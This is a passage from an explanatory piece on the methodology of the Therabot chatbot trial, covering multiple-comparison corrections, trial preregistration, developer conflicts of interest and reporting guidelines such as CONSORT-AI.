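The two depression values come from the means and standard deviations above, and the others come from The Mental Elf. All six results remain significant after Holm's correction, though the last would not after Bonferroni's. The Therabot findings therefore don't depend on picking the best of several outcomes.

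A trial that applies the Bonferroni correction to six outcomes needs about 54% more people to keep an 80% chance of detecting a given effect on each.

A correction only works if readers know how many tests the team planned. According to Syfrah (2023), which reproduces the Therabot trial's registry entry, the team registered the trial in August 2023, more than six months before the first participant joined. The three outcomes and both measurement times in the entry match the published ones. The entry is less specific about eating disorders, because it names a whole questionnaire, while the trial reported one scale from it.

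Teams can edit registry entries later, so readers should check the version from before the trial began. The copy on Syfrah dates from June 2025, after publication. A full analysis plan should also state the statistical model, how missing scores will be handled and the rules for excluding people. Of the 41 trials reviewed by Jabir and colleagues, 18 cited neither a protocol nor an analysis plan. The reviewers who ran the meta-analysis of 14 trials also registered their protocol late, while revising the paper.

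### When developers test their own chatbot

Jacobson was the trial's principal investigator, and his laboratory has been developing Therabot since 2019. In MindSite News' *Therabot Study Flawed and Biased*, a psychologist who chairs the Psychotherapy Action Network calls this dual role a clear sign of researcher bias. Developers often help study their own chatbots. They also ran the Limbic Care trial, and employees of the companies behind Flourish and Ash helped write the studies of those apps.

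Developers know their system well and can fix dangerous faults quickly, so it makes sense for them to run early trials. But they have reasons to hope for a good result, and many small decisions, such as which comparison to use or which participants to exclude, can bias a trial towards one. Registering the trial early limits some of these choices.

A team can reduce the risk further by sharing the data and by having an outside statistician analyse it without knowing which group is which. According to the trial's registry entry, the Therabot team will not share individual participants' data, so outsiders can't rerun the analysis. The strongest check would be a second trial, run by people with no stake in Therabot, that preferably compares it with another chatbot.

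### Reporting guidelines

The main guideline for reporting randomised trials is CONSORT 2025, a 30-item checklist that replaced the 2010 version. Authors who follow it report how many people they assigned, lost and analysed in each group, how they handled missing data, and what harms occurred. They also state where readers can find the protocol, analysis plan and data, and disclose their conflicts of interest. SPIRIT 2025 is the companion guideline for trial protocols.

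Chatbot trials should also follow CONSORT-AI, a 2020 extension for trials of artificial intelligence, by reporting the system's version, how people interacted with it and an analysis of its errors. For Therabot, the error analysis would include the 13 replies that staff had to correct. CHART, published in 2025, covers studies that assess the health advice chatbots give, so it suits tests of a chatbot's answers better than trials of its effect on symptoms. STROBE is the usual guideline for studies that follow a single group of users, such as the two Ash studies.
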